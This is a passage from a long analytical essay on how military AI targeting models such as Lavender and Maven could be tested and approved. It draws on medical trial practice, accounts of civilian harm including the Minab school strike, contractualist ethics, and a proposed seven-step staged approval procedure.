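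Kane and Chaudhry report that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks for AI models and does no independent benchmarking. Hospitals were in a similar position with Epic's first sepsis model until the Michigan researchers tested it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began to build clearer evaluation procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable, controllable AI but did not name an office to ensure this or provide money for the work.

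Congress had tried to fill the gap with the testing sandbox and the evaluation team, and it also authorised a governance subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadline for all three, and none of them existed.

In at least one official evaluation of Maven, the Pentagon's inspector general examined how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has integrated the system. The public entry for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* shows only that the report is classified and that it made one recommendation, which is also classified and still open. It is unclear whether the inspectors measured accuracy.

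Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who had a list of the conditions in which a detector fails would know how to hide from it. The FDA also keeps trade secrets. Independent testing is still possible, since people with clearances can work for an agency that doesn't buy or sell the model.

### The case for moving faster

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute requires them. The strategy also gives the department 30 days to adopt new frontier models. It argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI.

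The delays the department complains about are real. GAO found that 79 major weapon programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from ten years in 2019. Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while vendors may update a model every few weeks, so the version that officials approve may already be obsolete. If the newer model also makes fewer wrongful identifications, people may die because of the delay, much as London argued about diagnosis.

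Medicine has faced this complaint too. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while drugs awaited approval. The agency later introduced the exception that lets it approve some drugs based on a marker. Patients got drugs sooner, but some companies were years late with the trials meant to confirm the benefit.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed. They say many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, and they would give fast-changing models provisional security approval. But a security review only establishes whether the software endangers the network it runs on. Someone must still check whether the model does what the vendor claims, and Kane and Chaudhry would not relax that check.

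Their distinction is persuasive and suggests that the 30-day deadline is less of a problem than the lack of people and test data. A well-staffed team could score a new object detector in a few days if it had a secret, carefully labelled set of images, but without them even a much longer deadline wouldn't help. GAO adds that programmes often blame testing for delays when the tests have only shown that the plans were too optimistic.

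Even a well-staffed team cannot learn in 30 days how analysts will rely on a model after six months of use, or how an enemy will respond to it.

### How Israeli officers reportedly checked Lavender

Very little is public about how any army has tested a model that nominates people as targets. The fullest account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. The staff concluded that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists.

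This test was good in one respect, because a random sample of flagged people directly measures the positive predictive value in the real population, with its real prevalence, which a vendor's benchmark usually doesn't. If we assume a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be about 7 to 13 per cent. Among the roughly 37,000 people on the list, a 10 per cent error rate means 3,700 were wrongly flagged, with a range of about 2,400 to 5,000.

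The larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. They compared Lavender's output with other intelligence to judge whether someone was affiliated with Hamas. An armed force may attack a member of a group's fighting wing, but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Lavender reportedly flagged some police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people with the same name and nickname as a militant.

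If one in ten of the people the checkers marked as correct were civilians of this kind, the error rate would be 19 per cent (10 per cent plus a tenth of the other 90 per cent), and about 7,000 people on the list would be civilians. Checking a larger sample in the same way would not have revealed this.

The 10 per cent also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes lowered the threshold, which put more people on the list. Each time they did, they needed a new sample. The figure leaves out family members and neighbours killed in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly.

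Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a policeman or a man flagged because of his nickname. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn, who made the general point to a congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

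The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. If so, the accuracy of the analysts' final decisions matters more than the accuracy of the list, but the military has published no figures for either. The military reportedly designed and ran the check on Lavender itself and judged the results, and nobody outside the military has seen the sample.

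### Why nobody may know whether a strike was right

In the MASAI trial, doctors learned within two years which women had developed a cancer that screening had missed. A missile strike, by contrast, may destroy the evidence of whether the model identified the target correctly. The attacker usually can't visit the site, drone footage doesn't show who was under the roof, and a man killed in the strike can't explain his phone records. Investigators therefore often rely on the intelligence that led to the strike, which tends to support the original identification.

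Mistakes about buildings are easier to discover after a strike than mistakes about people. When a school is destroyed, people find exercise books in the rubble and parents mourn their children, so the mistake soon becomes public. If a model confuses a shopkeeper with a militant of the same name and he is killed, the records may permanently list him as a militant. Recorded errors will therefore understate the true errors of a model that nominates people more than those of a model that finds vehicles or buildings.

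Researchers have counted deaths themselves to measure how many the official records miss. Between 2016 and 2017 Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The New York Times Magazine*. They found that about one in five of the strikes by the US-led coalition had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate of one in 157 in the coalition's own figures. In Raqqa, in Syria, Amnesty International and Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, counted more than 1,600 civilian deaths from the coalition's 2017 offensive. When the two groups published their count in 2019, the coalition had acknowledged 159.

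Part of the reason is how the military investigates. For a 2020 study, Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic and the Center for Civilians in Conflict reviewed 228 US military investigations of civilian harm from 2002 to 2015. Investigators had visited the site in only 16 per cent of them.

Independent counts have weaknesses too. They rely partly on local reports, which may repeat propaganda or count a victim twice. They also measure civilian deaths, which can occur beside a correctly identified target. We can't convert these counts into a model's error rate, but they show that a low official figure is poor evidence of a low error rate.

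This makes it hard to tell whether a model is getting better. If *e* is the true share of strikes on wrongly identified targets and *q* is the share of those mistakes that investigators confirm, then

$$\text{recorded error rate} = e \times q$$

Suppose that 10 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target and investigators confirm one mistake in ten, so the recorded rate is 1 per cent. Engineers then update the model and halve the true rate to 5 per cent, while a new reporting office raises the share of confirmed mistakes to three in ten. The recorded rate rises to 1.5 per cent, and the update appears to have made the model worse. A force that closes its reporting office could see its recorded rate fall even as its model gets worse.

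Medicine has a similar problem with side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that doctors and others typically failed to report 94 per cent of the adverse reactions they could have reported. Reports are especially poor at revealing harms that are common even without the drug. Millions of people took the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, after its approval in 1999. Some had heart attacks, but doctors have little reason to blame a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with placebo.

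Medical researchers eventually found the answer by comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't. Armies have no control group for their strikes, but after capturing an area they could send investigators to a random sample of sites, including those where no one has complained. Khan and Gopal did roughly this with far fewer resources.

### The school in Minab

Two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the morning of 28 February, while parents were on their way to collect their children. Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths. In April the local prosecutor reduced the number to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a foetus. Airwars (2026) tried to match every name with sources independent of the government and rebuilt family trees to avoid counting anyone twice. It first confirmed 152 deaths and later raised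 its minimum to 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Counting the dead was difficult even at the site, because rescuers couldn't at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies.

Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the building off from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting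 its entry.

Several other checks could have caught the mistake. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The Pentagon keeps a list of sites that its forces must not strike, but a former official told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts under Hegseth had stopped updates to it. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* also quotes a US official who says the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school. Commanders can order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone did so here.

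Early reports suggested that AI might be to blame for a deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts and their old target lists. Albergotti argued that software that compared new satellite images with old ones, or simply searched the internet, might have prevented the strike. In August, Kane and Chaudhry also saw no sign of a discrete AI error.

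The role of software is less simple in a newer account, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation from September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review named three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

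These accounts are compatible. The model seems to have received a record that called the site a base, and to have ranked it accordingly. Nobody has produced evidence that a model mistook a school for a base. The users were wrong to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. If Maven didn't check the age of its records, it would have shown no warning even for a stale one, so users couldn't infer from the lack of a warning that the record was current.

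A laboratory can analyse a blood sample perfectly and still harm a patient if a nurse has put the wrong name on the tube, so hospitals check the labels as well as the laboratory. Similarly, suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 with out-of-date records and another ten that the model has misread. A test of the model alone would measure only the ten misreadings. Halving the model's mistakes would reduce the total from 30 to 25, while a vetting team that uses fresh images and catches four fifths of all the mistakes would reduce it to six.

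The military had cut back on this kind of vetting. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. The pace of the opening attack also left less time for other checks. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on that report.

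The Pentagon's own inquiry has moved slowly. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, the report had been nearly finished for months by October, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be released until after the midterm elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November.

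The military has admitted a mistake faster before. In August 2021 a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, and senior officers at first defended the strike. Journalists then showed that the driver of the targeted car worked for an aid organisation, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks after the strike. But no rule sets a deadline for such admissions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or publish an account after grave civilian harm.

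Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures may only speed up these errors. He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for software features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. The number of outdated records it misses is not public.

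## Ask who bears the risk and who agreed to it

A patient prescribed lithium bears the drug's risks but may also benefit from it, and can refuse it or stop taking it. A civilian whom a targeting model misclassifies as a fighter risks being killed, gains nothing from the error, and has no chance to refuse. Better testing could make such errors rarer, but the civilians affected would still have no say and nothing to gain.

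Doctors and health authorities sometimes impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them, so lack of consent alone doesn't show that using targeting models is wrong. But in most of those cases, the people at risk also stand to benefit, or the risk to each of them is tiny. Defenders of targeting models can claim something similar only if the models make civilians safer than they would otherwise be. Philosophers disagree about whether even that would justify the civilian deaths that still occur.

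### Treatment and research without consent

Surgeons operate on unconscious patients because the patients are likely to benefit and would probably agree. The likely benefit doesn't justify treatment if the doctor knows that the patient would refuse. In 1979 a Canadian doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, although she carried a card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. He may well have saved her life, but the courts awarded her $20,000 in damages. A commander has no grounds to presume that a civilian would agree to a strike.

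Emergency research is a closer comparison, because the treatment is unproven and the patient hasn't agreed to it. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows US researchers to enrol people who can't consent in time, such as patients in cardiac arrest. An ethics board must first find that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that taking part could directly benefit them. The researchers must consult the communities involved, publish the plan and its risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must also try to reach a relative who can object. If the patient dies before the researchers reach a relative, they must tell the family about the trial where feasible.

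An army could copy several of these safeguards, including the independent monitoring and the duty to inform families, but it couldn't provide the direct benefit to the person bearing the risk. A patient in cardiac arrest will probably die without treatment, whereas a civilian misidentified as a target may have been in no danger before the strike.

The other usual reason for waiving consent is that the risk is minimal. All the guidelines reviewed in *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* include this requirement, which generally means that harm must be both unlikely and slight. The harm from a missile strike is severe, so a strike doesn't meet this requirement no matter how rarely the model errs.

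Research can also endanger bystanders. Scientists sometimes infect volunteers deliberately to study a disease, and the volunteers could infect their neighbours. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that US rules set no specific limit on this risk and don't require the neighbours' consent. An ethics report on proposed Zika trials called for the risk to be close to zero. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* suggests that researchers can achieve this by isolating the volunteers while they are contagious.

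Steel explains why bystanders can't all have a veto. Suppose a man slightly endangers pedestrians by driving, but staying at home slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrians and the neighbour can't both be entitled to forbid the risk they face. Steel thinks communities consent to such risks through democratic law. This may cover Ukrainians near the front line whose own elected government uses a targeting model, but Iranian civilians had no vote in the United States. Where a community has no legitimate institutions, Steel thinks researchers may need to seek its permission directly, though they can sometimes proceed without it by reasoning as doctors do when they decide for an incapacitated patient.

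### Vaccines that paralyse a few people

Polio vaccination is the best medical precedent for a targeting model whose use kills some civilians, but fewer than relying on analysts would. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus that rarely causes paralysis. The last cases of wild polio in the United States were in 1979, but the vaccine kept paralysing five to seven people a year, according to *Individual freedoms versus collective responsibility*. The vaccine's risk was roughly one in a million, and by then it may have been more dangerous than the disease for a child who never travelled. But if many families had refused it, polio would probably have returned. The country later switched to an inactivated vaccine, which can't cause paralysis.

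In 2013 Israeli health officials found wild polio virus in sewage, although nobody had fallen ill. *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy* (Boas, Rosenthal and Davidovitch, 2016) describes how the government asked parents to give the live vaccine to children already protected by the inactivated one, mainly for the sake of other people. Parents could refuse, but people in close contact with vaccinated children had no such choice about the small risk they faced, which arises because those children can shed the virus for six to eight weeks.

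Where few people are immune, the weakened virus can also spread and regain its ability to paralyse. The *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 227 cases of paralysis from one type of vaccine-derived virus in 2025, and another 65 by late July 2026. Many people who catch such viruses were never fully vaccinated. Health authorities have therefore accepted that a programme will paralyse some people who never agreed to it, because it spares many more.

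The precedent is weaker than it looks because polio threatens the same population that bears the vaccine's risk, so the victims also stood to benefit. Health authorities can also change the vaccine when the balance of risks and benefits shifts. In *Stanley Plotkin, MD, Discusses Scientific Progress and the Complexities of Public Health*, the vaccine scientist argues that they should now use the oral vaccine as little as possible because it causes more paralysis than wild polio does. Some governments compensate the victims, and *Should more attention be paid to polio sequela cases in China?* describes a 2019 law under which China has done so. Health officials also don't pick out a particular child to infect, as a commander picks out a particular person when ordering a strike.

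### The reply that civilians gain too

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that civilians on the other side can benefit from autonomous weapons. They compare these civilians' risk of wrongful death from an all-human force with their risk from a force that includes the weapons. If the second risk is lower, the civilians are safer with the weapons, even though the weapons may kill some of them. Their analogy is a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse and drown the villagers, but they still gain if that is less likely than a deadly flood would be without it. On this argument, the claim that refusing an accurate model leads to more civilian deaths becomes a claim about each civilian's own risk.

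They add the demanding condition that *r*₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible. A model that makes fewer mistakes than tired analysts would still fail this test if an extra human check could reduce them further. They also reject the view that soldiers may increase the risk to enemy civilians to reduce their own. McMahan argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that this view isn't even minimally plausible for soldiers whose war has unjust aims.

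The comparison with a dam overlooks that an attacking army creates both risks, whereas the villagers' council didn't cause the floods. If a man fires a rifle over his neighbour's garden every evening and then buys a more accurate one, the neighbour is safer but has no reason to thank him. The comparison therefore works best when the war is justified and would go ahead without the model. Civilians in an unjust war can object that the attacker should not impose *r*₁ either. Even in a just war, *r*₂ may rise if the model leads to more strikes. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that weapons which spare the attacker's soldiers could make governments too ready to go to war.

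### Expected totals and justification to each person

If only expected totals matter, we should choose the option with the fewest expected wrongful deaths. Many philosophers think we must also be able to justify the choice to each person it affects. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the best-known theory of this kind, an action is permissible only under principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and we compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them up.

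Simpson and Müller illustrate the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among several ways to reduce the danger.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
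| Shift risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk to a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it exposes a million people to five times their original danger to make others safer. A third policy lowers everyone's risk, but by unequal amounts. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would resemble this third policy, because it would remove the risk to the attacker's soldiers and reduce the risk to the enemy's civilians.

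But a lower average risk can conceal a shift to a minority. Suppose that a million civilians each face a one in 10,000 risk of wrongful death, so that about 100 will die. A model cuts the risk to one in 25,000 for 980,000 of them but raises it to one in 1,000 for the other 20,000, who work for the police or civil defence, like some of the people Lavender reportedly flagged. Expected deaths fall to 59, but the smaller group faces ten times its earlier risk. To rule this out, testers would have to show that for every group *g*

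$$r_{2,g} \le r_{1,g}$$

With an opaque model, they may not know which groups to compare.

Contractualists also disagree about when to weigh people's objections. *Ex ante* contractualists weigh them before anyone is harmed, so they discount each objection by the probability of the harm. *Ex post* contractualists give full weight to the objection of whoever will foreseeably be harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that is.

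*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. On the *ex ante* view, we should choose the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, even though about 1,000 will die. On the *ex post* view, we should choose the safer one because a child who dies has a much stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg.

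Frick would reject a third vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom doctors can already name. Rüger then supposes that a laboratory has identified those children but lost the records. As far as anyone knows, the vaccine again has a 99.9 per cent chance of working for each child, so the *ex ante* view now allows it. Rüger finds it implausible that losing the records could make the vaccine permissible.

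His objection applies fairly strongly to opaque models. If a model always flags people with a certain pattern of phone calls, those people are already in danger, but nobody knows who they are. An *ex ante* contractualist who would reject the model if we knew their names might have to accept it just because we don't. Frick's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires a reasonable effort to find out who is at risk. A force that relied on this version would have to search for such patterns before using the model.

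The *ex post* view has the opposite problem, since it seems to forbid any activity that will foreseeably kill or maim someone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) defends the view using the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. An airline could pay each of them 50 cents in advance or pay $500,000 to anyone it injures. The two offers have the same expected value, but it would be callous to tell Jeb he has already had his 50 cents. Endörfer concludes that the *ex post* view can permit air travel if victims receive enough compensation afterwards.

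No payment can compensate someone for being killed. Endörfer thinks the *ex post* view can still permit a practice that will foreseeably kill people if it prevents a greater number of comparable harms. For example, we let ambulances break traffic rules because more people would die if they didn't. A targeting model could pass this test if it reduced wrongful deaths, but not if it only saved analysts' time.

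Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. Suppose two commanders each kill an innocent man because a model flagged him. One knew that 95 per cent of such flags were right, and the other knew that only 28 per cent were. On Lazar's view, the second killing is worse. The relevant probability is the chance that the person about to be killed is innocent, which can't be determined from a model's overall accuracy.

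### Reasons owed after a wrongful killing

Simpson and Müller also compare weapons with a drug, but their comparison is about its side effects, not an unknown mechanism. Mefloquine, which prevents malaria, can cause hallucinations. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations can't show whether the drug meets that standard. Similarly, one wrongful strike can't show whether a weapon is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller conclude that if the standard allows for some mistakes, and people have designed, tested and used the weapon properly, there may be nobody to blame for a civilian's death.

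They accept that the maker of mefloquine may owe compensation to a patient the drug harms. The patient's doctor may not know how the drug caused the harm, but she can usually also explain why she prescribed it, what warnings were on the label and what the alternatives were. Chan thinks patients are owed reasons like these before they decide on a treatment, and this patient knew them when accepting the risk.

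A force may have adopted a model because it was right in 95 per cent of tests. That doesn't explain to a family why the model identified their son, because the same could be said of everyone it flagged, including those it flagged by mistake. Legal scholars have long debated a similar problem. In a 1977 example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The chance that any one spectator sneaked in is 50.1 per cent, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win a case against a spectator on that probability alone.

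Courts accept some statistical evidence, such as a DNA match. But a match is based on a known feature of the defendant, and his lawyers can have the sample tested again. An opaque targeting model also flags a man based on information about him, but nobody can say which information, so his family can't show that it was wrong or had an innocent explanation.

In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. The strike killed many civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their investigation after finding that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present and had repeatedly checked this with an informant. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hanan, finding that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had fulfilled it. Because a person had made the judgement,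 the prosecutors could examine what he believed and what evidence he had. If an officer had approved the strike because of a model's score, they could have examined only the score and the test results.

People's accounts of their own reasons are often inaccurate, as the experiments that Kovite describes show, but an informant's report or a drone video exists independently of the officer's memory. A force can therefore use an opaque model and still give reasons, provided it has enough other evidence for each strike and keeps it. If a model finds a missile launcher and an analyst recognises it in the image, the force can show a court the image.

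Some philosophers think that respect requires more than this. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow bases an objection to autonomous weapons on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and not merely as part of a situation. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention, and that people no longer consider artillery disrespectful merely because it kills from a distance. They may be right that soldiers will get used to autonomous weapons too, but parents are less likely to stop wanting to know why someone killed their child.

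### What each view requires

| View | What a force must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by expected totals | Fewer wrongful deaths in total than without the model | No special bar, and no stricter standard than a fair comparison of totals |
| Justify the risk to each person beforehand | A lower risk for every group of civilians | A stricter standard of evidence, with results for each group |
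| Justify the outcome to those who die | More deaths prevented than caused | A bar on models that only save time or money |
| Give reasons for each killing | Evidence about the particular target that others can check | A bar on strikes based on a score alone |

Even someone who judges only by the number of lives lost has a practical reason to require evidence about each target, since investigators need it to find mistakes and prevent more of them. That person could still drop the requirement if it led to more deaths than it prevented. Anyone who thinks families are owed reasons would have to keep it even then, so the two would disagree about a model that identified individual fighters very accurately but whose choices nobody could explain.

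## Decide which uses test results can justify

Test results could justify using an opaque model to guide a missile onto a warship in open sea. They could justify using one to find armoured vehicles near villages only if an analyst confirms every vehicle. They can't justify using one to nominate people as targets from their phone and social-media data. The three uses differ in how far each gets through a seven-step procedure that stops when the evidence falls short.

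### Earlier proposals for staged approval

Two years before London defended opaque diagnosis, he and another philosopher, David Danks, proposed approving driverless cars in stages, much as regulators approve drugs. *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue* (Rea, 2017) describes the stages. Developers would first test the car in simulations, which take the place of pre-clinical trials. They would then test it on a few real roads with a trained "co-pilot", and later more widely under permits that regulators would relax as the car met its goals.

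London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why a single pass mark isn't enough. Engineers can set one for a brake because they know the conditions in which the brake will operate. A driverless car has to recognise what situation it is in, and nobody can list every situation beforehand. Regulators should therefore approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware, the software and the conditions the developers had in mind. If regulators approved a delivery truck for a few fixed routes, they would have to assess it again before it could deliver to any address in the city, even if its code had not changed. London and Danks consider two million miles without an accident fairly uninformative unless we know what kind of roads the car was on.

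They would let a regulator see all test data, restrict use and order changes. They acknowledge that other road users never agreed to take part in the later tests, but reply that the regulator could halt the tests on the public's behalf. No one with the power to halt tests of a targeting model acts for enemy civilians.

The US military already reviews autonomous weapons in two stages. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it in operations. At the second review, they check that testers tried it in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy actions, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) ordered an update to the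 directive by 3 September, but no public report says the Pentagon has issued it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken the safeguards.

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 recommendations that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, is not binding on any government. It calls for new tests every time a system is about to move to a different environment, for red teams, and for corrective action when a system in use misses its goals.

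In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The supplier would have to deliver a "model card" that describes the training data and its gaps, the known failures, and the uses the system is not certified for. The group wants certification this early because a force that has a system in the field is largely stuck with the supplier's choices.

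### The seven steps

The procedure below combines these proposals with the medical practices that justify relying on trial evidence.

1. Fix the indication and the version. Testers write down the task, the conditions and the excluded uses, and engineers lock the model. A model card could record all this before the contract. Stop if nobody can define the target precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition.
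2. Compare the model with the people now doing the task. Both work on the same cases, and testers score them against a ground truth that comes from neither. Stop if the model doesn't reduce wrongful identifications while finding as many targets, or if no such ground truth exists.
3. Test on data from other places. People who didn't build the model choose the data. Remove from the indication any place where the model does worse than people, and stop if too little remains to be useful.
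4. Test against an opposing team. Stop if the team finds a cheap way to make the model flag civilians and engineers can't fix it.
5. Run the model in shadow beside analysts. Stop if it makes clearly more mistakes on live data than the earlier tests predicted.
6. Allow limited use and follow up every outcome. Stop widening the use if investigators can't establish what the strikes hit.
7. Widen the use under surveillance. Suspend it if wrongful strikes reach a rate that officials fixed in advance.

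An updated model goes back to the first step. Testers who have kept their cases and equipment can repeat the early steps quickly.

The suspension rule in the last step has to allow for chance, because even an acceptable model will sometimes exceed its average error rate. Suppose officials will tolerate one wrongful strike in 100, and they suspend use if investigators find three or more in any batch of 100. A model with a true error rate of 1 per cent would reach that threshold in about 8 per cent of batches, and a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would reach it in about 88 per cent. But if investigators find only half of the wrongful strikes, the worse model would trigger suspension in only 46 per cent of batches. If officials instead suspended use after the first wrongful strike, even the acceptable model would have a 63 per cent chance of suspension in each batch.

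### Warships in open sea

A navy might want a missile whose onboard model can pick out enemy warships after jamming has cut the link to the operator. This case and the next two are invented, as are their test results.

The indication covers use against four classes of warship, with an infrared camera, in waters at least 50 kilometres from any coast or shipping lane, and excludes fog. The navy's crews now use a missile that steers towards the strongest radar echo in an area they have chosen, so testers compare the model with that missile. In 600 trial approaches with a merchant ship nearby, the old missile targets the merchant ship 30 times and the missile using the model does so three times. On images from another ocean, the model misses more warships but doesn't mistake more merchant ships for warships.

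The opposing team fools the model with a barge that carries a plywood warship. The navy would waste a missile on the barge but wouldn't necessarily kill any civilians. The team also manages to make a merchant ship look like a warship, but this takes weeks of welding.

For shadow running, the navy fits the camera and model to patrol aircraft for three months and records which ships the missile would have chosen. It can check these choices unusually reliably, because aircrews can read the names and numbers on hulls, and most large merchant ships broadcast their identity. The navy can also follow up during limited use, because if the missile sank a merchant ship, the owner, the insurer and the crew's families would report it missing.

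This model reaches the seventh step, but only for the waters in its indication. To use it near a harbour with ferries, the navy would have to start again from the first step. It also has to program the missile to ditch in the sea if the missile leaves the approved area.

Under the US directive, an operator who names a particular flotilla has selected a specific target, but one who tells a missile to attack any frigate of a certain class has not. This missile would therefore count as autonomous and need both senior reviews. The models in the next two cases would need neither review as long as a person approved each target, so the strictest review would apply to the use with the best evidence.

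### Armoured vehicles near villages

An army wants a detector that marks armoured vehicles in drone video of farmland. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) argues that a system for targeting at sea needs different tests from one for planning in a city. He works for Scale AI, which develops such tests. He recommends testing on thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. More scenes can't help a model tell identical trucks apart, so the army leaves pickups out of the indication and limits it to six types of tracked vehicle.

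In 2,000 test scenes, analysts working alone make 40 wrongful identifications. With the detector, they find as many armoured vehicles and make 25 wrongful identifications. In a second region, the detector's false alarms triple, mostly because of farm machinery that was missing from its training images, and analysts do no better with it than without it. Engineers add local images to the training set and repeat the steps with the new version.

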